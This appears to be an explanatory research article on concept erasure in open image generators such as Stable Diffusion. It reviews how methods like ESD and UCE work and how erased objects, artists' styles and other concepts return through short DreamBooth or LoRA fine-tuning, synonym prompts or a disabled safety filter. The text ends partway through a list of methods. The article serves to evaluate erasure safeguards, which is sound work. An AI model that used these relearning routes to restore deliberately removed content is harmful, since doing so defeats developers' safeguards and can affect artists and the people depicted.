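# How erased concepts return to open image models through fine-tuning, LoRAs and model merging

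## What concept erasure, fine-tuning, LoRAs and merging do to an image model

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an object (a golf ball), an artist's style (Van Gogh), a person's likeness or a whole kind of content. Developers erase concepts mainly because training a new generator on cleaned-up data is very expensive. The original model and the erased model are each a checkpoint, a saved file holding all of a model's weights. Many developers publish their checkpoints, and anyone who downloads an erased model can continue training it. Some people do this to teach the erased concept back, which is called relearning. Others train on different pictures and bring the concept back unintentionally, which is called resurgence. How easily either happens depends on what the erasure changed in the weights.

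### How the generator works

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights have been public since 2022. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the model into three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands it back into an image. A text encoder, typically taken from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), turns the prompt into vectors. The third part, which most erasure methods act on, is the U-Net, a network that removes noise from latents.

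Training goes like this. The training program takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent $z$, picks a random timestep $t$ and adds random noise $\epsilon$, more of it for larger $t$. The U-Net receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the timestep and the caption's embedding $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

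Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the U-Net's prediction. A network can separate the noise from a picture captioned "a golf ball on grass" only if its weights hold some information about how golf balls and grass look. Minimizing the loss over a web-scale dataset puts that information in the weights, even though the formula doesn't refer to golf balls.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats, often for about 50 steps. In practice it runs the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt (which gives a prediction $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$) and once without ($\epsilon_{\text{without}}$), and exaggerates the difference:

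$$\epsilon_{\text{used}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. The term in brackets is roughly what the prompt contributes to the picture, and one of the main erasure methods works by flipping its sign.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers, and Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out the mechanics. The text encoder produces one vector $c_i$ for each token, a token being a word or part of one. A cross-attention layer multiplies each vector by two matrices to get a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. Each patch of the half-finished picture supplies a query $q$. The layer compares that query with every key, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values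 in those proportions:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a \propto \operatorname{softmax}(q k^\top)$$

For the prompt "a golf ball on grass", patches in the middle of the image might draw mostly on the value for "ball", and patches at the bottom on the value for "grass". Since the text enters only through $W_k$ and $W_v$, editing those two matrices can stop a word from producing its usual image without changing any other layer.

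A model's ability to draw a thing also lies partly in layers that don't take the prompt as input. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar images of a car, one of which came from a prompt without the word "car". The cross-attention layers' contribution depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed to the car's features either way.

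### Ways of erasing a concept

The same paper introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which fine-tunes the model away from the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, which predicts the noise with and without the concept's name as the prompt. It then trains the new model, when given that name, to predict this target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

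Both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy, and $\eta$ sets the strength. ESD trains the model to subtract the prompt's contribution, which guidance would normally add. The method needs only the concept's name, because the original model supplies the training signal. The ESD-x variant tunes only the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt mentions him. The ESD-u variant tunes only the other layers and also removes Van Gogh-like features from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for objects or anything that should disappear however the prompt is worded.

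UCE (Unified Concept Editing) does no training at all. Gandikota and colleagues look for a new matrix $W$, in place of the old $W_k$ or $W_v$, that sends each concept in an edit set $E$ to the output of some harmless substitute $c_i^*$ ("Van Gogh" to "art", say) while leaving a preservation set $P$ alone:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

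This is a least-squares problem with an exact formula for its solution, and the whole edit takes under a minute. UCE leaves the rest of the U-Net's weights unchanged.

MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines a closed-form edit with training. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the text encoder spreads information about a concept across the whole prompt. The original model could still draw a puppy after the vector for "puppy" was replaced with that of the end-of-prompt marker. MACE therefore first edits $W_k$ and $W_v$ to remove the concept from the words around it. It then trains one small LoRA (explained below) per concept to suppress attention to the concept's name, and finally solves for a single pair of matrices that reproduces the effects of all the LoRAs.

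*SalUn* (saliency unlearning; Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) chooses which weights to change by how strongly each one affects the loss on images of the concept, rather than by layer. By default, it selects the most sensitive half. It then tunes only those weights, so that the model's prediction for the concept's prompt matches its prediction for a different prompt.

The remaining two methods add small modules and leave the original weights untouched. SPM, from Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, gives each layer two trained vectors, so that a layer computing $y = Wx$ becomes

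$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

The first vector detects the concept in the input, and the second pushes the output away from it. Users can attach the same pair to other models derived from Stable Diffusion without retraining. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small trained eraser after each cross-attention layer, amounting to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. Both methods erase the concept only while the module stays attached.

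These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiments behind them mostly use Stable Diffusion 1.4, now an old model. Later work still uses cross-attention editing to some extent. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, while MACE does not carry over to autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece. *Mosaic* (2026) adapts MACE's fusion formula to a transformer, the kind of network that replaces the U-Net in many newer generators. *Empty SPACE* (2026) starts from UCE's least-squares problem and also requires the edited matrix to be sparse.

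### Fine-tuning, DreamBooth, LoRA and merging

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new captioned images, using the same noise-prediction loss, and can change every weight. An illustrator might fine-tune a model on a few thousand drawings so that it favours one style.

DreamBooth, which Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues published in 2022, is fine-tuning for a single subject: it ties a new word to something shown in a few images. Suppose the subject is one particular teapot. The user captions the photos "a [new word] teapot" and trains on them with the usual loss. With so few photos the model soon starts drawing that teapot for every prompt with "teapot" in it, so DreamBooth adds a second term. Before training, the model generates a batch of ordinary teapots, and training then mixes those in under the plain caption. In noise-prediction form:

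$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2}_{\text{instance loss}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{pr}}_{t'}, c^{\text{pr}}, t')\|_2^2}_{\text{prior-preservation loss}}$$

The first term covers the user's photos, and the second covers the self-generated images $z^{\text{pr}}$ with their plain caption $c^{\text{pr}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Prior preservation protects the model's general concept of a teapot, but if somebody had earlier erased churches from the model, neither term would train it to keep them erased.

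LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on instead of the weights themselves. For a weight matrix $W$ it learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $D$, and adds their product:

$$\hat{W} = W + BD$$

A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 4, $B$ is 1,280 by 4 and $D$ is 4 by 1,280, so training adjusts only 10,240 numbers, about 0.6% as many. This limits the changes a LoRA can make, because it must reduce its input to four numbers. That is usually enough for a style or a subject, and the file is small, which is why so many LoRAs circulate on model-sharing hubs, the websites where users publish and download checkpoints and LoRAs. SPM's pair of vectors is in effect a rank-1 LoRA, with 2,560 numbers for a matrix of this size, though Lyu and colleagues also vary its strength with the prompt.

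Merging combines checkpoints by arithmetic on their weights, for instance by averaging them, without any training.

Erasing a concept and teaching one use much the same tools. MACE removes a concept with LoRAs that take 50 training updates each, and ESD takes 1,000 updates with one image at a time. Both are very short compared with Stable Diffusion's original training, so it would be a little surprising if they removed everything the model had learned about a concept.

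### How researchers score whether a concept is present

For objects, the usual score is classifier accuracy. The researchers prompt the model for the concept several hundred times, give the pictures to an image classifier and count how often it recognises the object. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten everyday classes one at a time with ESD-u, generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and got results like these:

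| Erased class | Recognised, original model (%) | Recognised, erased model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 |
| Average of ten classes | 78.2 | 12.6 |

Church is the exception. The erased model left out the crosses but still drew the buildings. The averages also obscure a side effect, since recognition of the nine classes not targeted for erasure fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

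Such scores can differ widely between papers, even for the same erasure method. Fan and colleagues ran ESD on the same ten classes, with nearly the same prompt and the same type of classifier, and reported that only 1.4% of church images were still classified as churches, compared with 54.2% in the other test. Because the tests were almost identical, the gap more likely comes from how each team trained its erased model. A claim that ESD erases churches, or fails to, therefore means little without those training details.

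Styles have no natural classifier, so researchers often use the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles with MACE, the score for prompts naming those artists fell from 29.63 to 22.59, while for 100 artists they meant to keep it barely moved, from 28.90 to 28.58. It is hard to say what seven points of CLIP score look like. Human ratings are easier to read. The ESD study showed 13 participants real works by an artist and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that a further image came from the same hand. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and images from models erased with ESD-x averaged 1.12. (Genuine works by the artist managed only 3.85, so the scale has a low ceiling.)

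The standard tool for checking whether a real person appears in an image is a celebrity detector, a face classifier trained on well-known people. After Lu and colleagues erased 100 people at once, recognition of those people fell from 96.48% to 4.31%, and recognition of 100 others fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues use the same detector in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). To check for a fictional character, they ask a model that answers questions about images whether the character appears in the picture, and who does.

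All these measures share a weakness, because they score pictures made from a list of prompts and don't examine the weights. Lu and colleagues tested a model from which UCE had erased automobiles. Asking for an automobile by name produced a recognisable one 4.73% of the time, but asking with synonyms produced one 37.25% of the time, about half the original model's rate of 75.91%. Huang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model that no longer draws cars may still draw jeeps because the edit affected the word "car" but not "jeep". Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) showed for seven methods, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that prompts well outside the usual test lists can also bring erased concepts back without any training. A low score therefore shows that the tested prompts fail, but doesn't by itself measure how far the model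 is from drawing the concept again.

A low score on an erased concept can also mean that the erasure damaged the model as a whole. The UCE paper reports that erasing 100 artists left the CLIP score on ordinary captions at 30.08, close to the original model's 31.32, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06. A model with that much damage fails to draw Van Gogh partly because it follows all prompts badly. Careful researchers therefore report results for retained concepts as well as erased ones.

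### A service, an erased model and a filtered model

What an erasure has to withstand depends on the user's access to the model. Someone who uses a generator through a website or an API receives only images and can influence them only by changing the wording of the prompt. The operator can screen prompts, steer the generation or check the output. Lu and colleagues accept that such safeguards work in this setting, but point out that people with the source code can bypass them. The first Stable Diffusion release included a filter for unsafe images, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public.

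A user who has the weights of an erased model can train it, attach LoRAs to it or merge it with other checkpoints. Erasure was supposed to handle this case. In the abstract of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues claim that because their method changes the weights, it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That is reasonable if circumventing it means switching off a filter, but it is a much stronger claim if the user can train the model further, and the paper's experiments, which score images generated from prompts, don't test whether erasure survives such training.

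Developers train a filtered model from scratch on data from which they have removed the concept as far as possible. Fan and colleagues describe retraining without the unwanted data as the gold standard for unlearning, and they judge methods that need less compute against it. They retrained a model on small images with all airplanes removed. When prompted for an airplane, it drew unrelated things, and its pictures of the other classes stayed good. Retraining at full scale takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered for explicit images, took about 150,000 GPU-hours.

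Stable Diffusion 2.0 is also an imperfect example of filtering, because the filter missed some material. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from the filtered 2.0 and 134 from an erased version of 1.4. The erased model produced the fewest, but the concept may be easier to restore in it than in the filtered model. The erased model was trained on the unfiltered data and then received a short correction, which may be all that someone fine-tuning it has to undo. The filtered model was trained on far less of the material, so someone fine-tuning it has to teach it most of the concept from scratch.

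## Teaching an erased concept back with a small amount of training

Teaching an erased object or style back to Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes a few minutes on one graphics card for most of the erasure methods tested this way. These figures come from two studies, one that used DreamBooth on ten objects and five painters' styles and another that trained a small LoRA on Van Gogh's style. DreamBooth and LoRA training are standard tools, and the person using them doesn't need to know how the developer erased the concept.

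### Ten objects and DreamBooth

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, begin with the point that erasure methods constrain what a model does with certain prompts, and not what it could do in general. Let $X_{\text{target}}$ be the images that show the concept and $C_{\text{target}}$ the prompts that the erasure covers. Perfect erasure would then mean

$$p_\theta(x \in X_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{\text{target}}$$

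where $\theta$ again stands for the weights. Liu and Zhang count a concept as not genuinely removed if a small change $\delta$ to the weights, together with some prompt $c'$, makes the probability positive again:

$$p_{\theta+\delta}(x \in X_{\text{target}} \mid c') > 0$$

The papers don't define "small", which matters because any image generator will draw golf balls with enough training on them. The useful measure is therefore how much training an erased model needs to relearn the concept, although a low figure doesn't by itself prove that the concept was still in the weights.

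The first version of the paper, from May 2025, tests ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A second version extends the work to six erasure methods and several base models.

Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth test for golf balls starts, roughly, with a checkpoint from which ESD or UCE has erased the concept. They caption a few golf ball pictures "a photo of a [new word]" (the main text mentions a small reference set but gives no number). They add pictures of a more general category under a plain caption, as DreamBooth's prior-preservation term requires. They train the U-Net on both sets for 500 steps, giving the two terms equal weight. Then they generate new images and count how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognises a golf ball.

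| Object | Original model (%) | After ESD (%) | ESD, then DreamBooth (%) | After UCE (%) | UCE, then DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 98.50 |
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 78.50 |
| English springer (a spaniel) | 89.25 | 0.00 | 82.25 | 1.50 | 75.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 81.00 |
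| Garbage truck | 78.75 | 0.00 | 41.00 | 11.00 | 88.00 |
| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0.00 | 36.75 | 3.00 | 27.50 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 15.00 |
| Parachute | 93.00 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 0.85 | 80.00 |
| Tench (a fish) | 68.00 | 0.00 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 29.50 |
| Average | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 58.25 |

On average, 500 steps bring recognition back to 63% of the original model's rate after ESD and 78% after UCE, but the recovery varies a lot between objects. The spaniel returns almost fully in the ESD model, while the tench gets less than a third of the way. Liu and Zhang note that DreamBooth's pictures sometimes differ noticeably in style from the original model's, with the tench as a clear example. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the classifier failing to recognize objects in an unfamiliar style.

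The golf ball result for UCE is strange because the relearning run lowered the share of images in which the classifier found golf balls from 68.5%, which meant UCE had barely erased them, to 15%. Training on a handful of pictures can narrow the range of what a model draws, which may have happened here, but the paper doesn't explain the drop. The tables also give one figure per object with no measure of spread, so no single row deserves much weight.

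Liu and Zhang conclude that UCE is particularly vulnerable to DreamBooth because it changes so little of the model. The averages support this less well than they seem to, since recognition rose by about 47 points for both UCE and ESD, and UCE finished higher because it started higher. Without the golf ball, the gain is 58 points for UCE and 48 for ESD. The methods probably do differ somewhat, but this one outlier hides the difference in the averages.

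In four of the ten rows, the UCE model scored higher than the original. For example, it drew recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.25% before the erasure. In those cases, the reference pictures must have taught the model something new as well as undoing the edit.

Their other test, which uses a different form of fine-tuning, brought average recognition to 76.68% after ESD and 48.80% after UCE.

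### Four minutes on a gaming card

In Liu and Zhang's tests, the DreamBooth training took an average of about 245 seconds over three runs, or about two training steps per second. They used a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

They took this measurement on the cassette player, which is an unfortunate choice because the original model's cassette players pass the classifier only 6.75% of the time, so there was hardly anything to restore. The timing should still carry over to the other objects, because the number of steps was fixed at 500 and a step takes about as long whatever the pictures show. But it only gives the length of a run. The time a model needs to reach some level of recovery might vary by object, with a chain saw coming back well before step 500 and a tench needing many more steps.

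DreamBooth attaches the pictures to a new word, so a run can succeed without making the phrase "golf ball" work again. That matters to a researcher who wants to know what the erasure did to the old phrase, but much less to a user who wants pictures of golf balls and can type the new word.

Liu and Zhang call the wider problem a "potential paradox" in the development of erasure and personalisation. Users want open models that can learn a new subject from a few pictures, and the same training can teach a model an erased concept. A developer can't easily block one use while allowing the other, since the training program receives only pictures and captions. Liu and Zhang expect other personalisation techniques to restore erased concepts as well as DreamBooth does.

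### Painters' styles in the same study

Liu and Zhang tested the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, using CLIP to score how well the images matched a description such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". For Van Gogh, the score was 0.189 in the original model, 0.055 after ESD and 0.492 after relearning with DreamBooth. The averages across the five painters were 0.219, 0.093 and 0.666. With UCE instead of ESD, the averages calculated from the paper's table rows are 0.211, 0.100 and 0.459, although the paper prints slightly higher averages for the first two.

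The relearned models' scores in the last column are hard to believe. They imply that these models reproduce the painters' styles two or three times as well as the original did, and Liu and Zhang do describe some styles as restored beyond their original condition. But CLIP similarity between a picture and a fitting caption is normally around 0.25 to 0.3 (the MACE paper's scores are the same kind of number multiplied by 100). Liu and Zhang's relearned Rembrandt scores 0.870 and their relearned Caravaggio 0.971, far above that range. The last column most likely uses a different or rescaled measure. The scores rose for all five painters after both erasure methods, so the styles probably did come back to some extent, but the figures don't show how far.

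### Van Gogh's style with a LoRA

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence on styles in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They introduce an erasure method called CeFlune and, in one experiment, deliberately restore Van Gogh's style after CeFlune and five other methods have erased it from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The other methods are ESD, SPM, UCE, ConceptPrune (which removes selected weights) and AdvUnlearn (which trains the erasure against prompts designed to defeat it).

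Li and colleagues freeze each erased model and attach a new rank-4 LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices in each of the U-Net's attention layers. The LoRA has about 800,000 trainable parameters, roughly 0.1% of the size of the U-Net. They train it on captioned pictures in Van Gogh's style, using a set of 2,000 that the original model generated, ten from each of 200 prompts. Training runs for 100 steps with the ordinary noise-prediction loss and one picture per step.

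They report an erasure rate, which is the share of test images in which an artist classifier doesn't detect Van Gogh:

$$\text{erasure rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{images in which the classifier detects the style}}{\text{all test images}}$$

The original model scores 0%, partly because Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which it had produced a detectable Van Gogh five times out of five. The test is also lenient, since an image counts if Van Gogh is anywhere among the classifier's ten best guesses, so the style might look weaker to a person than these rates suggest. The change after LoRA training is still real, because ESD's images failed the same test 90% of the time beforehand.

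| Erasure method | Erasure rate before LoRA training (%) | Erasure rate after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 90 | between 1.5 and 18.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | between 1.5 and 18.5 |
| SPM | 53.5 | between 1.5 and 18.5 |
| UCE | 43.5 | between 1.5 and 18.5 |
| CeFlune | 99 | 0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92 | 72.5 |

The UCE and SPM rows are less informative than the others. UCE had left Van Gogh's style detectable in more than half of the images, so the LoRA had less to restore. The ESD and CeFlune models had almost stopped producing the style, so their results are more striking. CeFlune's erasure rate had already fallen to 6.5% by step 50.

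The LoRA was trained on one picture per step, so training had used at most 50 of the 2,000 pictures by step 50 and at most 100, or 5% of the set, by step 100. Each picture used would normally appear only once. The experiment therefore measures relearning from about a hundred pictures, and somebody repeating it wouldn't need to collect thousands.

The training pictures probably made the task easier, though, because they came from the original model and show Van Gogh's style exactly as Stable Diffusion 1.4 used to draw it. Anyone who has that model can just use it, but a user who has only the erased model would have to train on reproductions of real paintings, with captions from somewhere else. That might take more steps, and Li and colleagues didn't test it. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth test is closer to what such a user would do, although it makes many passes over a few pictures instead of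 one pass over many.

AdvUnlearn is the exception in the table, keeping most of its effect after 100 steps. This may be because AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, while the LoRA in this experiment sits in the U-Net and can only adjust how the image layers respond to the prompt vectors they receive. The 72.5% therefore shows resistance only to 100 steps of one kind of LoRA, and the rate might not hold after 500 steps or under other kinds of fine-tuning.

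Li and colleagues treat fast restoration as partly a failure, but they write that it "may be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes", and they suggest that future methods should allow for such changes. This view suits them because their own method was undone most completely, but it has some merit. Suppose a developer erases an illustrator's style at her request, and she later licenses it. A small LoRA would bring the style back without retraining the model, and since the erased weights stay frozen, removing the LoRA would return the model to its erased state. However, anyone else who has the weights can train the same LoRA without a licence.

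### Erasing usually takes longer than relearning

Relearning also seems to take less training than erasure. Liu and Zhang restored much of what ESD had removed with half as many updates as ESD's standard run, and Li and colleagues did so with a tenth as many.

Li and colleagues timed how long each method takes to erase parachutes on NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre card. AdvUnlearn took 53 hours, ESD 3.45 hours, SPM 3.2 hours, CeFlune 36 minutes, ConceptPrune 23 minutes and UCE 1.4 seconds. Li and colleagues give no running time for the Van Gogh LoRA, but at the two steps per second of Liu and Zhang's run, its 100 steps would take about 50 seconds. At that speed, only UCE erases a concept faster than a user could teach it back. The cards differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between hours and minutes is too large for hardware alone to explain.

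Taking longer to erase a concept doesn't reliably make it harder to teach back. ESD takes nearly six times as long as CeFlune, yet with both methods the concept returned within 100 training steps. AdvUnlearn was by far the slowest and also the most resistant, but that could easily be a coincidence, since the comparison covered only six methods and one painter.

Both studies score the concept being relearned, but neither reports how the training affected the model's other images. A DreamBooth run that restores the spaniel might, for example, make images of other dogs worse. Prior preservation is meant to limit that kind of damage, and a user can detach a LoRA when it isn't needed.

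### Styles, people and newer models

Van Gogh's style seems to come back more easily than most objects. After ESD, the LoRA made it detectable in at least 81.5% of images within 100 steps, whereas 500 steps of DreamBooth brought average classifier accuracy for the ten objects to 47%. However, the studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result. The style test used more and better-matched pictures, and it counted a match anywhere in the classifier's top ten predictions, while object accuracy normally counts only the top one. There is also reason to expect a real difference, because a style can show in colour and brushwork anywhere in the picture, while a French horn has to have the right parts in the right places. Settling the question would take a single study that teaches both back with the same method and number of pictures.

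There's no obvious reason to expect DreamBooth to work worse on people than on objects, but neither study tests whether an erased person's likeness comes back.

All the figures above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Li and colleagues also apply CeFlune to newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of open transformer-based generators from Black Forest Labs, but they ran the Van Gogh LoRA test only on version 1.4. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang (2025) finds that erased concepts in FLUX-type models remain open to attack, although attacks designed for Stable Diffusion work less well there. This gives reason to doubt erasure on FLUX, but it doesn't establish how many pictures or training steps relearning would take. Relearning is likely to be possible, since LoRA training works on transformers too. The training time could be quite different, because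 the newer models are much larger and each step takes longer.

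## What relearning speed shows about forgetting

Erasure may have removed a concept even if it comes back after four minutes of training, because the relearning run itself shows the model pictures of the concept. Ruiz and colleagues designed DreamBooth to teach a model new subjects, such as a particular teapot, from a few photos. So when a golf ball returns after 500 steps of DreamBooth, as in Liu and Zhang's test, the model may have learned about golf balls from the training photos, as it would about a new teapot.

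Telling these explanations apart requires a control model that never learned the concept and gets the same training on the same pictures. If the control also draws golf balls after 500 steps, the erased model's speed is no evidence that anything remained in its weights, but if the control needs 5,000 steps, the erased model very probably had a head start.

### A measure of savings

One number can express that head start:

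$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{erased}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{erased}}$ is the number of training steps the erased model needs to reach a chosen threshold, such as a classifier recognising a golf ball in half of its pictures. $T_{\text{never}}$ is the number the never-trained model needs. In an invented example, the never-trained model needs 200 steps. An erased model that needs 20 has savings of 1 − 20/200 = 0.9, so it skips nine tenths of the training steps. One that needs 150 has savings of 0.25 and must learn most of the concept again. Savings of zero mean that both models need the same number of steps, and a negative value means that the erased model needs more.

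Psychologists have used savings since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much faster he learned them the second time. An image model learns golf balls alongside everything else in its training data, so there is no separate first learning time for golf balls. Its relearning time has to be compared with the time the never-trained model takes to learn them.

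Research on machine unlearning, the wider field of removing data from trained models, uses similar measures. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of passes over the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on it. The Anamnesis Index refines this measure by adding a control. It is the unlearned model's relearn time divided by that of a model retrained without the data, where relearning ends once a model comes within a set margin of the original's accuracy. $S$ is one minus a ratio of this kind.

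Low savings don't prove forgetting either, because a badly damaged model learns everything slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this in language models. Models unlearned with the RMU and Adaptive-RMU methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed material after modest retraining, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. An image model that follows every prompt badly would probably be slow to relearn golf balls too, so a savings figure needs to come with scores for concepts the developer meant to keep.

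### Models that never learned the concept

Controls can change the conclusion drawn from a relearning test. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) studies image classifiers, which label images rather than generate them. For each of ten classes, it includes a model that was retrained without that class and scores 0% on it. An existing relearning test then raises the score to between 39% and 86%, averaging 70%. These models had never learned the class, so the gain can't come from leftover memory of it.

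Models that unlearned the class through fine-tuning reach an average of 59% in the same test. This is lower than the control's figure, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuning only hid the class. In the study's own relearning test, the fine-tuned models are also lower, averaging 15% compared with 23% for the retrained models.

No published study seems to have compared how many training steps an erased text-to-image model and a filtered one need to learn the same concept from the same pictures. It is therefore unknown how much faster models erased with ESD, UCE and the other methods relearn a concept than filtered models learn it.

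*Art-Free Generative Models* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-image model trained on almost no graphic art. The team started with roughly ten million captioned photographs, removed those whose captions mentioned paintings, drawings or similar art, then removed those that CLIP matched to art terms, leaving 9.1 million. In hand-checked samples of 10,000, the filter reduced the number of images containing art from 315 to about 70, mostly sculptures and no paintings. They trained the autoencoder and the U-Net from scratch and replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, which learned from text alone. The model is built like Stable Diffusion 1.4, but when prompted for a famous painting it produces an unrelated image in no recognisable style.

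Ren and colleagues then taught the art-free model the styles of 17 artists, using a rank-1 LoRA and a new word for each. Each LoRA trained on 10 to 40 paintings for 1,000 steps of five pictures, so training used each painting about 125 to 500 times. They also trained the same kind of LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked people which model's pictures were closer in style to the artist's real work. People chose the art-free model's pictures about half the time (52.6%).

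A model trained without paintings can learn to imitate a painter about as well as one trained on a great many. So a researcher who finds Van Gogh's style in an erased model after 1,000 LoRA steps can't conclude from that alone that the style survived the erasure. This also limits what filtering the training data can achieve, since a user with a few dozen paintings can add a style the developer left out.

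But Ren and colleagues compare finished LoRAs and don't count the steps to any threshold. They stopped training at 1,000 steps, though Stable Diffusion might have learned each style in 100 and gained little from the other 900. Dividing the 100 steps of Li and colleagues' Van Gogh LoRA by these 1,000 therefore wouldn't justify a savings figure of 0.9. The two experiments also differ in rank, batch size, pictures and scoring.

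A proper control takes a lot of compute. Ren and colleagues report that training their model took 11,432 GPU-hours, which is less than a tenth of their figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but far more than any erasure method takes. A substitute would be to teach the original model a comparable object that it can't draw, such as a ball with an unfamiliar design, and use the training time as $T_{\text{never}}$. This would be a worse control, since objects differ in how hard they are to learn, but it would take minutes.

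Other results from the same study do show a difference between the two models. StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture into new pictures without training, reached a style score of 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.22 on the art-free model, and 0.34 on the art-free model with its LoRA. Textual inversion, which searches for a new word vector, also works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but fails on the art-free model. Neither method changes the model's weights, so both depend heavily on what the model has already learned and are better suited than LoRA training to testing whether a concept is still there.

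### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) test erased models mainly without further training. (This is Kevin Lu, not the Lu of the MACE paper.) They propose two accounts of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still produce the concept, but the concept's name steers it somewhere else. In destruction-based removal, the name still steers the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to produce it under any conditions, so it produces something close to it instead.

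Bayes' rule gives a compact way to see the difference. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right, $p(x)$, is how likely the model is to produce the image with no prompt at all, and the second is how well the prompt fits the image. Avoidance changes only the second factor, for the words "golf ball". Removal lowers $p(x)$ for every image that contains a golf ball. Relearning should therefore be slower after removal than after avoidance, where it should be quick because training only has to reconnect the words to images the model can already make.

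Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten objects and three painters' styles. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they tested:

- RECE, which repeats closed-form edits to catch whatever still triggers the concept.
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that still work and trains the model against them.
- Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on images of the concept.
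- A task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before a round of training. Here the training makes the model draw more of the concept, and the method then moves the weights the opposite way.

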